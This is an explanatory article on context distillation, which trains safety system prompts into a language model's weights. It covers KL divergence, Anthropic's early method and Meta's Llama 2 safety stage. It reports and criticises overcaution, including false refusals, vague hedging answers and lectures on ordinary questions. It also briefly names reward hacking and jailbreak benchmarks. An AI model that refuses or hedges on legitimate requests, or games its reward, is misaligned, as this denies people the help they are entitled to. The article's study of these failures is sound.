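# Context distillation of safety system prompts into model weights

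## Background: prompts, fine-tuning and refusals

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as if a certain piece of text were in its prompt, even when the text is absent. In the safety version, the text is an instruction to answer carefully or responsibly. A developer collects the model's answers under this instruction, then trains the model to give the same answers without it. Meta made the method a named stage in training its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 has revived it in several new forms.

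### What a prompt changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chat models, sets out:

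$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1)\, P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_{<T}).$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token, $x_T$ is the last, and $x_{<T}$ denotes all the tokens before the last. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The context is everything a model's output is conditioned on. It includes the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and any text the developer has placed before them. A preprompt is text placed before the user's message to steer the answer. It is usually a system prompt, which the company running a chatbot writes and the user normally never sees. A safety preprompt asks the model to answer safely or responsibly, or to refuse certain requests.

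If a user asks how to build a pipe bomb, putting "You decline dangerous requests" before the question makes an answer that opens with "I can't" more probable and one that opens with "First, take" less probable. The model now draws its answer from $\pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over answers, $\theta$ its weights, $c$ the preprompt, $x$ the user's message and $y$ the answer. The preprompt doesn't change the weights, so removing it restores the old probabilities for the next question.

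### Two ways of changing the weights

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Further training makes such a model answer questions and then stop.

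In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For each example the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

a quantity that is small when the model gives high probability to every token of the given answer. The sum runs over the answer only. The prompt serves as context and adds nothing to the loss, since nobody wants the model to get better at writing users' questions. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained this way on 27,540 commissioned examples, having set aside millions of weaker ones from outside sources. Context distillation depends on this division between prompt and answer: a developer can generate an answer under one prompt and train on it under another.

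Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody, or some model, to produce the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs people only to choose between answers. From their choices the developer trains a reward model: a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The training loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

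where $y_c$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 2 amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. If the judgements were about safety, the result is a safety reward model.

Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The chat model writes its own answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Touvron and colleagues, like most people who use the method, subtract a penalty from the score:

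$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty a chat model can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

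### KL divergence

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. Because it averages over $P$ alone, swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.

This matters when one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) describe the two cases in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, averages over what the teacher would write. It penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher makes likely, so the student has to cover the teacher's whole range. Minimising it is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on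 answers sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, averages over what the student would write. It penalises the student for writing tokens that the teacher makes unlikely, but barely penalises it for never trying some of the teacher's options.

Suppose a teacher starts half of its answers to some question with "Sure" and half with "Sorry", while the student starts 1% with "Sure" and 99% with "Sorry". Using natural logarithms, the forward KL divergence is about 1.61 and the reverse about 0.64. As the student's share of "Sure" approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse levels off near 0.69. A student trained with reverse KL can therefore lose half of its teacher's behaviour and incur only a bounded penalty. The penalty in RLHF is also a reverse KL, with the earlier model in the teacher's place, so it penalises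 new behaviours heavily and lost ones fairly lightly.

### Where safety data comes in

Developers can add safety data at each of these stages. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta's annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw unsafe replies, then wrote safe and helpful replies to them. For the reward model, people compare answers to such prompts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept these comparisons separate from their helpfulness data. Their crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, picked the *more* harmful of two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from that reply. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but Bai and colleagues thought it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. In the reinforcement learning stage, developers can reuse the provocative prompts and score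 the model's answers with the reward model.

Not every training recipe includes safety data at every stage. A recent example is Olmo 3, a family of open models with public training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the data table, reports about 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's supervised stage, including 10,957 from CoCoNot, a dataset about when not to comply, and 49,965 from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of harmful and harmless requests. Smaller portions of both also appear in the 150,000 preference pairs, on which the developers train the model directly, without a separate reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts for the "Think" version as covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and does not list safety as a category.

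*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often the 7-billion-parameter models gave unsafe answers at each training stage. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% for the "Instruct" version after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.9% for the finished model after preference tuning. On a second test, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The stages differ in their data as well as their method, so the final rise is only weak evidence against preference tuning. The much larger drop after supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence that ordinary supervised examples reduce unsafe answers, and this is the baseline that context distillation has to beat.

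### Refusals, false refusals and vague answers

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. For example, a user asks for a text message that poses as their grandmother's bank and requests her PIN, and the model says it won't write one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also counts a reply as a full refusal if it offers only alternatives to what the user requested. It counts a reply that first declines and then answers anyway as a partial refusal.

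A false refusal occurs when a model declines a legitimate request because of a safety concern that does not apply. For example, a parent asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix, and the model replies that it cannot help with making toxic gas. Many papers call this over-refusal. Touvron and colleagues do not count refusals as false when the model really lacks the ability, such as when it declines to join a video call.

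A vague answer gives general cautions instead of the requested content, without actually refusing. For example, a model asked how much ibuprofen a healthy adult can take in a day might say that every medicine carries risks, that people differ and that a pharmacist can advise, but never give the figure printed on the packet. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that putting too much weight on avoiding harm produces "safe" replies like this, which don't give people what they need.

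Vague answers are also the hardest of the three to count. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, regardless of its accuracy or relevance. The simplest automatic counters search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which a vague answer need not contain. These counters can also mistake other responses for refusals, as one did when GPT-4 told a user it was sorry to hear about their dead hamster. A training method could therefore lower the measured rate of false refusals just by replacing refusals with vague answers.

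Four tests come up repeatedly in this literature. The first three check whether a model complies with harmful requests, often using a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the model's safety training.

- HarmBench: Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, and the score is the share of attempts that get the model to carry one out.
- StrongReject: Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, use 313 forbidden prompts and grade how specific and convincing each answer is, so an empty answer scores zero, just as a refusal does.
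- WildJailbreak: besides its 262,000 training examples, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) provides a separate test of 2,000 harmful requests in jailbreak wording and 250 harmless ones that look similar.
- XSTest: 250 safe prompts that share their vocabulary with dangerous ones ("kill a Python process") measure false refusal, and 200 unsafe counterparts catch models that simply answer everything.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six current models on prompts from ten public test sets. It found that the classic tests of false refusal, such as XSTest, are close to saturated because the models now refuse few of the safe prompts in them. A good XSTest score is therefore little evidence of how good a 2026 model is, though the test still separated good models from bad ones in 2023.

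### From the prompt to the weights

One of those older comparisons shows how much a safety preprompt can affect refusals without any change to the model's weights. Röttger and colleagues tested the same Mistral 7B model with no system prompt and with its developer's "guardrail" prompt. The guardrail prompt raised full refusals of unsafe prompts from 23.5% to 87.5%. False refusals also increased, with full refusals of safe prompts rising from 0.8% to 9.6% and partial refusals from 0.8% to 9.2%.

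They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with the system prompt and 14% without it. In both conditions, it fully refused more than 97% of the unsafe prompts. After criticism, Meta dropped the system prompt, which required no retraining. The remaining 14% refusal rate on safe prompts came from the weights, so deleting text could not lower it. But the weights also provided nearly all of the model's ability to refuse unsafe requests, so that ability remained even without a system prompt. What does a developer gain and lose by training the effect of a safety prompt into the weights?

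## What context distillation is

Anthropic introduced context distillation in December 2021, mainly to save space. Its researchers had written a prompt of about 4,600 words that made a plain language model behave like an assistant. It consisted of 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens that their models could read at once, and processing it used extra computing power and memory. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, moved its effect into the weights by fine-tuning with the loss

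$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, which stays the same throughout, and $X$ is text from a large corpus. The initial model is $p_0$. Its weights stay frozen, and it reads $X$ with the prompt in front. The model in training is $p_\theta$, which reads $X$ alone. In practice the comparison runs token by token:

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

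At each position in the corpus, the student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible next tokens, regardless of which token comes next in the text. The corpus only provides the positions at which to compare the student's distribution with the teacher's.

Fine-tuning on the prompt's text is simpler than context distillation, but it teaches the model something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common. It recognizes the sequence only after seeing a few of the numbers, and even long fine-tuning never taught the models to start a new text at 64. Fine-tuning moves $P(X)$ towards $P(C)$, the distribution the prompt came from, while prompting gives $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution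 of text that follows the prompt. Similarly, fine-tuning a chatbot on the sentence "You decline dangerous requests" would make it more likely to write that sentence, but not necessarily to decline dangerous requests.

### Anthropic's recipe and results

Half of the training text was ordinary pretraining data. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and was formatted as conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers put the prompt before each piece of text and ran their 52-billion-parameter model over it. At every position, they stored the log-probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 65,536, and grouped the rest into a 51st category. They then trained the student to match those 51 values on the same text without the prompt. In April 2022, Anthropic reused this method to prepare models for RLHF, training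 on 350 million tokens with a learning rate that started at a twentieth of the pretraining rate and fell steadily to zero.

Students of every size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained on the same stored probabilities, so only the largest learned from a prompted copy of itself. The smaller students also learned to imitate a much bigger model.

To test the result, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 comparisons, split between helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Each pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the model passes if it favours the better. The prompt raised the scores, especially in large models, and distillation had a similar effect. Distillation also beat fine-tuning on the prompt's text, though much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added a short prompt at test time.

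Harmlessness scores also rose, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompt seems to have conveyed a character, and the larger models could infer some of the behavior that goes with it. This is encouraging for safety preprompts, which also can't list every dangerous request, but the evidence is fairly thin. The models only chose between prewritten answers, and with about 50 comparisons per category, the standard error is 6 or 7 percentage points. Some of the people who wrote the prompt also wrote the comparisons.

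In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the continuations. Without any intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text. Prompting and distillation both reduced average toxicity, by about the same amount in the largest models. Some of this reduction may have come from the way the openings were presented, because only the prompted and distilled models received them inside a request for a *non-toxic* continuation.

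The other effects were small. On TruthfulQA, a test designed so that larger models would do worse, distillation slightly improved the largest models. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both prompting and distillation slightly reduced accuracy. Contractors who chatted with two models side by side preferred the prompted model to its distilled copy about 53% of the time. They preferred the full prompt to one with a single example conversation by a similar margin. Askell and colleagues regarded this as weak evidence that distillation loses something. The contractors were judging helpfulness and honesty, not harm.

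Anthropic stopped distilling models before RLHF within a year. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started RLHF directly from pretrained models, because reinforcement learning improved models so much more than distillation did that distilling first brought little benefit.

### The general form

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned the technique into a general way of training. The developer supplies a stock of inputs $x$ and two templates. The teacher template $T_{\text{teacher}}$ wraps each input in detailed instructions or examples, and the student template $T_{\text{student}}$ leaves most of these out. The developer also supplies an extractor $f$, which picks out the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn. Training then minimises

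$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log p_\theta\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big].$$

Anthropic's version is the special case in which the student sees only the bare input and the extractor keeps the teacher's entire output. An extractor can also remove written reasoning. Snell and colleagues had a small model add eight-digit numbers step by step, then trained a student on only the final sums. The student's accuracy without written working rose from 0% to 95%.

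With a single context, the student usually performs no better than the teacher. On ten language tasks graded by overlap with reference answers, a student given no instructions scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after. The teacher, which was given the instructions, scored 43.4.

Distillation also carries over side effects. In a test of changing single facts, Snell and colleagues checked whether the model still correctly recalled related facts that should have stayed the same. The student's score on these fell from 80 to 48. The teacher, whose prompt contained the new fact and a request to leave others alone, scored only 58. If a safety preprompt makes the teacher refuse harmless questions, the student will probably refuse them too.

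Developers revise their safety instructions, so it matters whether a later distillation can replace an earlier one. Snell and colleagues trained a model to associate four index numbers with four classification tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When they paired every number with inputs from all four tasks, the student reached 70% accuracy under the new numbering. Given the wrong number, it scored only 16% on the task the input came from, as it should if it follows the number. When they paired each number only with its own task's inputs, the student reached 68% under the new numbering but still scored 61% when given the wrong number, because it had learned to recognise the task from the kind of input and largely ignored the number. The second distillation did replace the first, but the choice of training inputs determined which cue triggered the new behaviour.

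### Three ways to match the teacher

The original form trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed corpus. The student gets a full distribution to learn from at every position, but the developer needs access to those probabilities, and the corpus may look little like a chatbot's answers.

In a second form, the teacher answers each user message $x$ with the preprompt $c$ in its context, and the student trains on the stored answer $y$ with the ordinary supervised loss. The student receives only text, so people can read and filter the answers before training. Meta used this form for Llama 2. A sampled token carries less information than a distribution, so it gives a noisier training signal. Snell and colleagues therefore compared distributions at each position in the sampled answers, approximating each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

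Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, also define context distillation using sampled answers, with the same model as teacher and student. They name safety prompts as prime candidates for distillation because these prompts otherwise have to stay in the context for as long as the model is in use. They warn that training on a single question risks overfitting, so each context needs a varied set of questions.

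A newer form has the student write the answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student respond without the context, then run the teacher over the same response with the context in front. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)\right],$$

an average over user messages $x$ and the student's responses $y$, where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. At position $t$, $q_t$ is the student's distribution over the next token, given $x$ and the response so far. The teacher's distribution, $p_t$, also takes the context $c$ into account. If the student starts to comply with a dangerous request, the teacher's probabilities show how a model with the preprompt would continue from that very point.

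Training is off-policy when the student learns from stored text, and on-policy when it learns from text it generates during training. An off-policy student learns to continue text that came from elsewhere, but in use it has to continue its own. A student trained only on responses that refuse from the start may never have learned to switch to refusing after it opens with "Sure, here's how".

The choice of which model writes the training text is separate from the choice of KL direction. Ye and colleagues use reverse KL with on-policy training, but *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) defines both off-policy and on-policy distillation with the same forward KL and changes only which model writes $y$.

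### A worked example

Consider one risky request, and sort all possible answers into refusing, hedging and complying. The teacher has a safety preprompt and the student does not. To see what training would do first, one needs the gradients with respect to the student's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, give them as

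$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the teacher's probability for option $j$, $q_j$ the student's, and $z_j$ the student's logit. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. In the table, "first push" means this initial movement, and the divergences are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

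| | Refuse | Hedge | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Student's probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Terms of KL(teacher ‖ student) | 1.664 | 0.061 | −0.139 | 1.586 |
| Terms of KL(student ‖ teacher) | −0.208 | −0.041 | 2.218 | 1.970 |
| First push, forward KL | +0.70 | +0.05 | −0.75 | 0 |
| First push, reverse KL | +0.40 | +0.24 | −0.64 | 0 |

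The refusal term dominates the forward KL divergence of 1.59 because the teacher usually refuses and the student seldom does. The compliance term dominates the reverse KL divergence of 1.97 because the student usually complies and the teacher almost never does. Although different terms dominate, both divergences push compliance down hardest, and they differ in what they push up. With forward KL, 93% of the upward push goes to refusing. With reverse KL, 63% goes to refusing and 37% to hedging, because the reverse correction scales with the student's own probabilities and this student hedges as often as it refuses.

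If we follow the gradients in small steps, the student's hedging under reverse KL climbs to about 0.22 before falling back to the teacher's 0.15, while under forward KL it barely passes 0.15. A developer who stopped a reverse-KL run partway could therefore get a student that hedges more than the teacher. A real network can't adjust three kinds of answer this freely, so the example shows a tendency rather than predicting a rate.

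Both directions of KL lead to the same result if the student is trained enough and can represent everything the teacher does, but they differ when it can't. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks, where only reverse KL concentrates the curve on one peak. The problem should be milder when teacher and student are copies of one model. When Anthropic distilled its largest model's prompted behaviour back into that same model, the loss fell very low.

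### How it differs from neighbouring methods

In ordinary knowledge distillation, a student imitates a different and usually larger model. Their weights differ, so the student has something to learn even when both see the same prompt. In context distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights and differ only in the context they see. Without the preprompt, the loss at the start of training would be zero. Some work combines the two methods, as Anthropic did with its smaller students. Ye and colleagues also allow a larger teacher, in which case an improvement could come from the context or from the teacher's greater ability.

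Fine-tuning on human-written answers can use the same loss as context distillation, which trains on the teacher's answers instead. A person can write something that the model would never have produced under any prompt, whereas context distillation can only pass on what the preprompt already brings out. However, context distillation makes better use of a few written examples. Snell and colleagues tested this on turning English questions into database queries. Training directly on four worked examples gave 13.4% accuracy, while putting them in the teacher's prompt and distilling its answers to newly generated questions gave 22.1%. With eight examples, the accuracies were 18.9% and 27.9%.

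In *Efficient LLM Context Distillation*, Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for small models, which did better when fine-tuned on labelled examples than when distilled. However, they took the fine-tuning results from an earlier study, and many of their distilled models scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions. Neither experiment concerned safety.

Constitutional AI is the method most similar to context distillation. Bai and colleagues had a helpful model answer a harmful request, criticise its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They repeated this for four revisions per request, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, leaving out the principles and critiques. As in context distillation, the student is trained on answers shaped by instructions, without the instructions themselves. But a preprompt steers an answer from its first token,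 while a revision also depends on the model's first draft.

The procedure could fit Snell and colleagues' general form if the draft and critique are treated as intermediate work that the extractor removes. The student would still not be a copy of the teacher, because the model that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned lacked the teacher's helpfulness training. Large models revised almost as well without the critiques.

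### When a filter discards most of the answers

Developers often check the teacher's answers before training on them. Suppose a filter throws most of them away. Is the method still context distillation?

In a loose sense it is. A model that saw the preprompt wrote every answer, and the student learns them without it. *Distillation* is an elastic word in any case: *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) keeps it for a method that selects among the teacher's answers, partly by whether they are correct. But the strict definition is that the student learns to behave as the model behaved with the context, and a filter changes that target. If the teacher's answers pass with probability $a$, then the distribution of passing answers lies

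$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{filtered teacher} \,\|\, \text{teacher}) = \log\frac{1}{a}$$

away from the teacher's own. A filter that keeps one answer in five moves the target by 1.61 nats. In the worked example, the preprompt had moved the model by 1.59.

Suppose the filter in that example rejects refusals, perhaps because the developer is worried about false refusals. It keeps one answer in five, and of those, 75% hedge and 25% comply. A student trained on these answers would mostly hedge, mainly because of the filter, since the original model hedges only 15% of the time with the preprompt and 10% without it.

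Other kinds of selection do not change the target. A developer can drop whole questions, for example by keeping only harmful requests, and the student will still learn the teacher's full range of answers to the remaining questions. Ye and colleagues tried several candidate contexts and distilled the one that worked best, which selects a teacher without editing its answers.

For Llama 2, Meta kept an answer generated with the safety preprompt only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer. Any gain in safety could therefore come from the preprompt, the filter or both. To separate their effects, a developer can sample several answers without the preprompt, apply the same filter, train a second student on the answers that pass, and compare the two students.

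## How Llama 2 used it for safety

Meta released the Llama 2 chat models in July 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their safety training used context distillation alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Touvron and colleagues noticed that after training on a few thousand demonstrations, Llama 2 often wrote safe answers that were more detailed than the average annotator's. They stopped collecting demonstrations and had annotators compare answers instead. Context distillation fits that change because the model writes the safe answers itself, though people still have to write the difficult prompts.

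### From hostile prompt to training example

For each prompt, the stage runs like this:

1. An annotator writes a prompt intended to draw out an unsafe answer and labels it with a risk category.
2. The model answers the prompt as it stands.
3. The developer puts a safety preprompt in front of the same prompt, and the model answers again.
4. The safety reward model scores both answers.
5. If the second answer scores higher, the developer keeps it for training.
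6. The model trains on the kept answers, each paired with the prompt alone.

The same model is both teacher and student here. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many prompts went through this stage, how many preprompts they used, or what share of the new answers they kept.

The risk categories fall into three groups: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. Annotators also varied the style of attack, using techniques such as misspellings, role play and false premises. Touvron and colleagues distilled only on these adversarial prompts, because adding a safety preprompt to ordinary requests made the answers worse and led to more false refusals.

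This restriction may protect ordinary users less than it seems to. Meta's safety test prompts in the unqualified-advice group include a question about how to find out whether one has cancer and a prompt from someone with $20,000 of credit card debt who wants to buy a new car. People ask chatbots such things every day with no hostile intent. Meta used the same categories to collect its training prompts, so some of those were probably just as ordinary, and the model would have learned extra caution on them directly.

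### The preprompts

Touvron and colleagues generated safety preprompts automatically by filling templates with adjectives that people associate with good behaviour, such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". They reasoned that the model would connect these words with traits they wanted in its answers. The templates left errors in some of the published examples. One begins "You are an responsible and safe assistant", and another has the word "assistant" twice in a row.

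Some of the examples describe a character, such as a "responsible and safe" assistant that never gives an insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate answer. When in doubt, this assistant should point out what is problematic about the question instead of replying "I don't know". Another example sets up a discussion between a human and a "knowledgeable and empathetic" assistant who moves the conversation in a positive direction. A third describes the user's question as already flagged as unsafe and instructs the model to give a safe and positive response.

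These wordings probably have different effects. A description of character leaves open whether anything is wrong with the question. The flag marks the question as problematic in advance, so a model that accepts the flag has little reason to look for a harmless reading. An instruction to point out what is problematic makes a lecture likely. This does little harm when the user wants help with fraud, but it could do a lot when the user has credit card debt.

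The most specific preprompts use the annotator's label. They name the risk category and give a template for the answer. The one for criminal or fraudulent content has four steps:

- deal with any immediate danger, for instance by pointing a user who talks about committing a violent crime towards law enforcement;
- refuse, and explain that the model's policy rules out helping with illegal activity;
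- add context, such as legal alternatives;
- encourage the user to rephrase the request without the illegal part.

For explicit content, the template instructs the model to offer empathetic support if the user is a victim of violence or abuse, and then to refuse to write explicit material. Both templates resemble Meta's guidelines for annotators writing responses, who were supposed to address immediate safety concerns, explain the risks and then add further information where possible.

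Because the preprompts vary, the student learns a blend of them. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, a 2024 paper on prompt templates, accordingly describes the stage as distilling several safety prompts into the model. Before any selection, the target for a prompt $x$ is

$$\bar{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} w(c \mid x)\, \pi_0(y \mid c, x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before distillation and $w(c \mid x)$ is the share of answers to $x$ that the developer generates with preprompt $c$. For the category-specific preprompts, $w$ depends on the annotator's label, which the student never sees. It has to recognise a request for help with fraud from the wording alone and then answer in the way the fraud template asks for. This gives distillation an advantage over simply leaving the preprompt in place. A developer who wanted to use the templates in a live chatbot would need a separate system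 to choose the right one for each message.

### An answer template at work

Touvron and colleagues compare the model's responses to one request under both kinds of preprompt. The user asks for a silly guide meant to convince someone that the moon landing was a hoax. With the generic preprompt about an empathetic assistant, the model refuses and says the landing was real. It recommends scientific evidence and credible sources, and adds that conspiracy theories can be disrespectful to the people involved.

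The other preprompt puts the question in the false information category. Its template instructs the model to refute any misinformation immediately, provide evidence with sources, and point the user to further reading. The model replies that spreading false information goes against its programming rules, then recommends fact-checking and critical thinking.

Touvron and colleagues present the tailored preprompt as more relevant than the generic one. The answer it produced does drop the remark about disrespect and stays closer to the question of how to check a claim. But it contains no evidence or sources, and unlike the generic answer, it never says that people landed on the moon. It leaves out most of what the template specified. Neither answer allows for the possibility that a "silly" guide is a joke.

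This example shows that a preprompt can ask for something quite specific and still produce a fairly standard refusal, which the student then learns. A developer who writes better instructions therefore also has to check that the answers follow them. One example can't show how often the model followed its templates.

### Choosing between the two answers

A safety preprompt can worsen an answer that was already good. Touvron and colleagues found that the model tended to overemphasise the preprompt and raise generic concerns, which made its answers vague even for some adversarial prompts. The selection rule in step 5 is meant to catch these cases.

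The table below applies the rule to four invented prompts, with invented answers and scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, as Meta's do. The percentage is the predicted chance that a person would judge the new answer safer. It comes from converting both scores back to the reward model's raw scale and applying the background section's formula for pairs of answers.

| Prompt | Original answer | Answer with preprompt | New answer safer? | Keep it? |
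|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get into my neighbour's bank account? | Suggests ways to guess the password (0.08) | Declines and says this is a crime (0.91) | 99% | Yes |
| Write a leaflet saying vaccines contain microchips. | Writes it, with a disclaimer at the end (0.35) | Declines and describes what vaccines contain (0.82) | 89% | Yes |
| My flatmate is drunk and won't wake up. Should I let him sleep it off? | Says to call an ambulance and turn him on his side (0.93) | Talks about responsible drinking (0.74) | 18% | No |
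| Which painkillers shouldn't I take with alcohol? | Names them and explains the danger (0.62) | Says to ask a doctor about any medicine (0.71) | 60% | Yes |

The original answers score 0.50 on average, and the answers with the preprompt score 0.80. Choosing the higher-scoring answer to each prompt raises the average to 0.84. This rule helps most on the flatmate question, where it prevents a general talk about drinking from replacing urgent, correct advice. Touvron and colleagues don't specify whether a prompt whose original answer scores higher is dropped from training or kept with that answer.

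The rule keeps the worse answer to the painkiller question because it is based only on safety, and a vague answer is rarely unsafe. Meta also had a separate reward model for helpfulness, but the rule, as described, doesn't use it. Elsewhere in the paper, Touvron and colleagues give both scores for several answers to a request for comedy roast jokes. One version of the model supplied insults and told the user not to take them seriously, which scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness. A version trained on much more safety data refused, which scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. Those answers come from a different experiment, but the rule would have selected the refusal if they had been the two candidates here.

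Small differences in score are also unreliable. On Meta's safety test set, the reward model matched people's preferences 94.3% of the time when they considered one answer significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when the difference seemed negligible or they were unsure. The rule treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.80. The percentages in the table are probably too extreme, because Meta trained the reward model to score answers further apart when people had rated them as clearly different. A developer could require a minimum lead before replacing an answer, but would then keep fewer new ones.

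The filter can produce a large gain even if the preprompt has no effect, because it keeps the second answer only when that answer scores higher. Suppose both answers are random draws from the same distribution, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second answer then scores higher half the time. In those cases, it scores 0.67 on average and the answer it replaces scores 0.33, so the average score doubles.

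### What Meta measured

Touvron and colleagues support the context distillation stage with two graphs of safety reward model scores. The first compares the distribution of scores for answers generated without a preprompt, with a generic preprompt and with a category-specific template. The generic preprompt raises the scores, and the template raises them further. The second graph shows how the scores of individual answers changed. Low scores often rose a lot, while some high scores fell.

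The upward shift is good evidence that the preprompts changed the answers in the intended direction, because it covers the answers as a whole, not only the best-scoring ones. The extra gain from templates is a little harder to interpret. The templates closely resemble Meta's guidelines for safe answers, which annotators followed when they made the comparisons used to train the reward model. The model could therefore be expected to score answers in that format highly. Touvron and colleagues checked their reward models against separate human ratings and found that average scores rose with rated quality, but they did this on their general test sets, not on the answers produced with preprompts.

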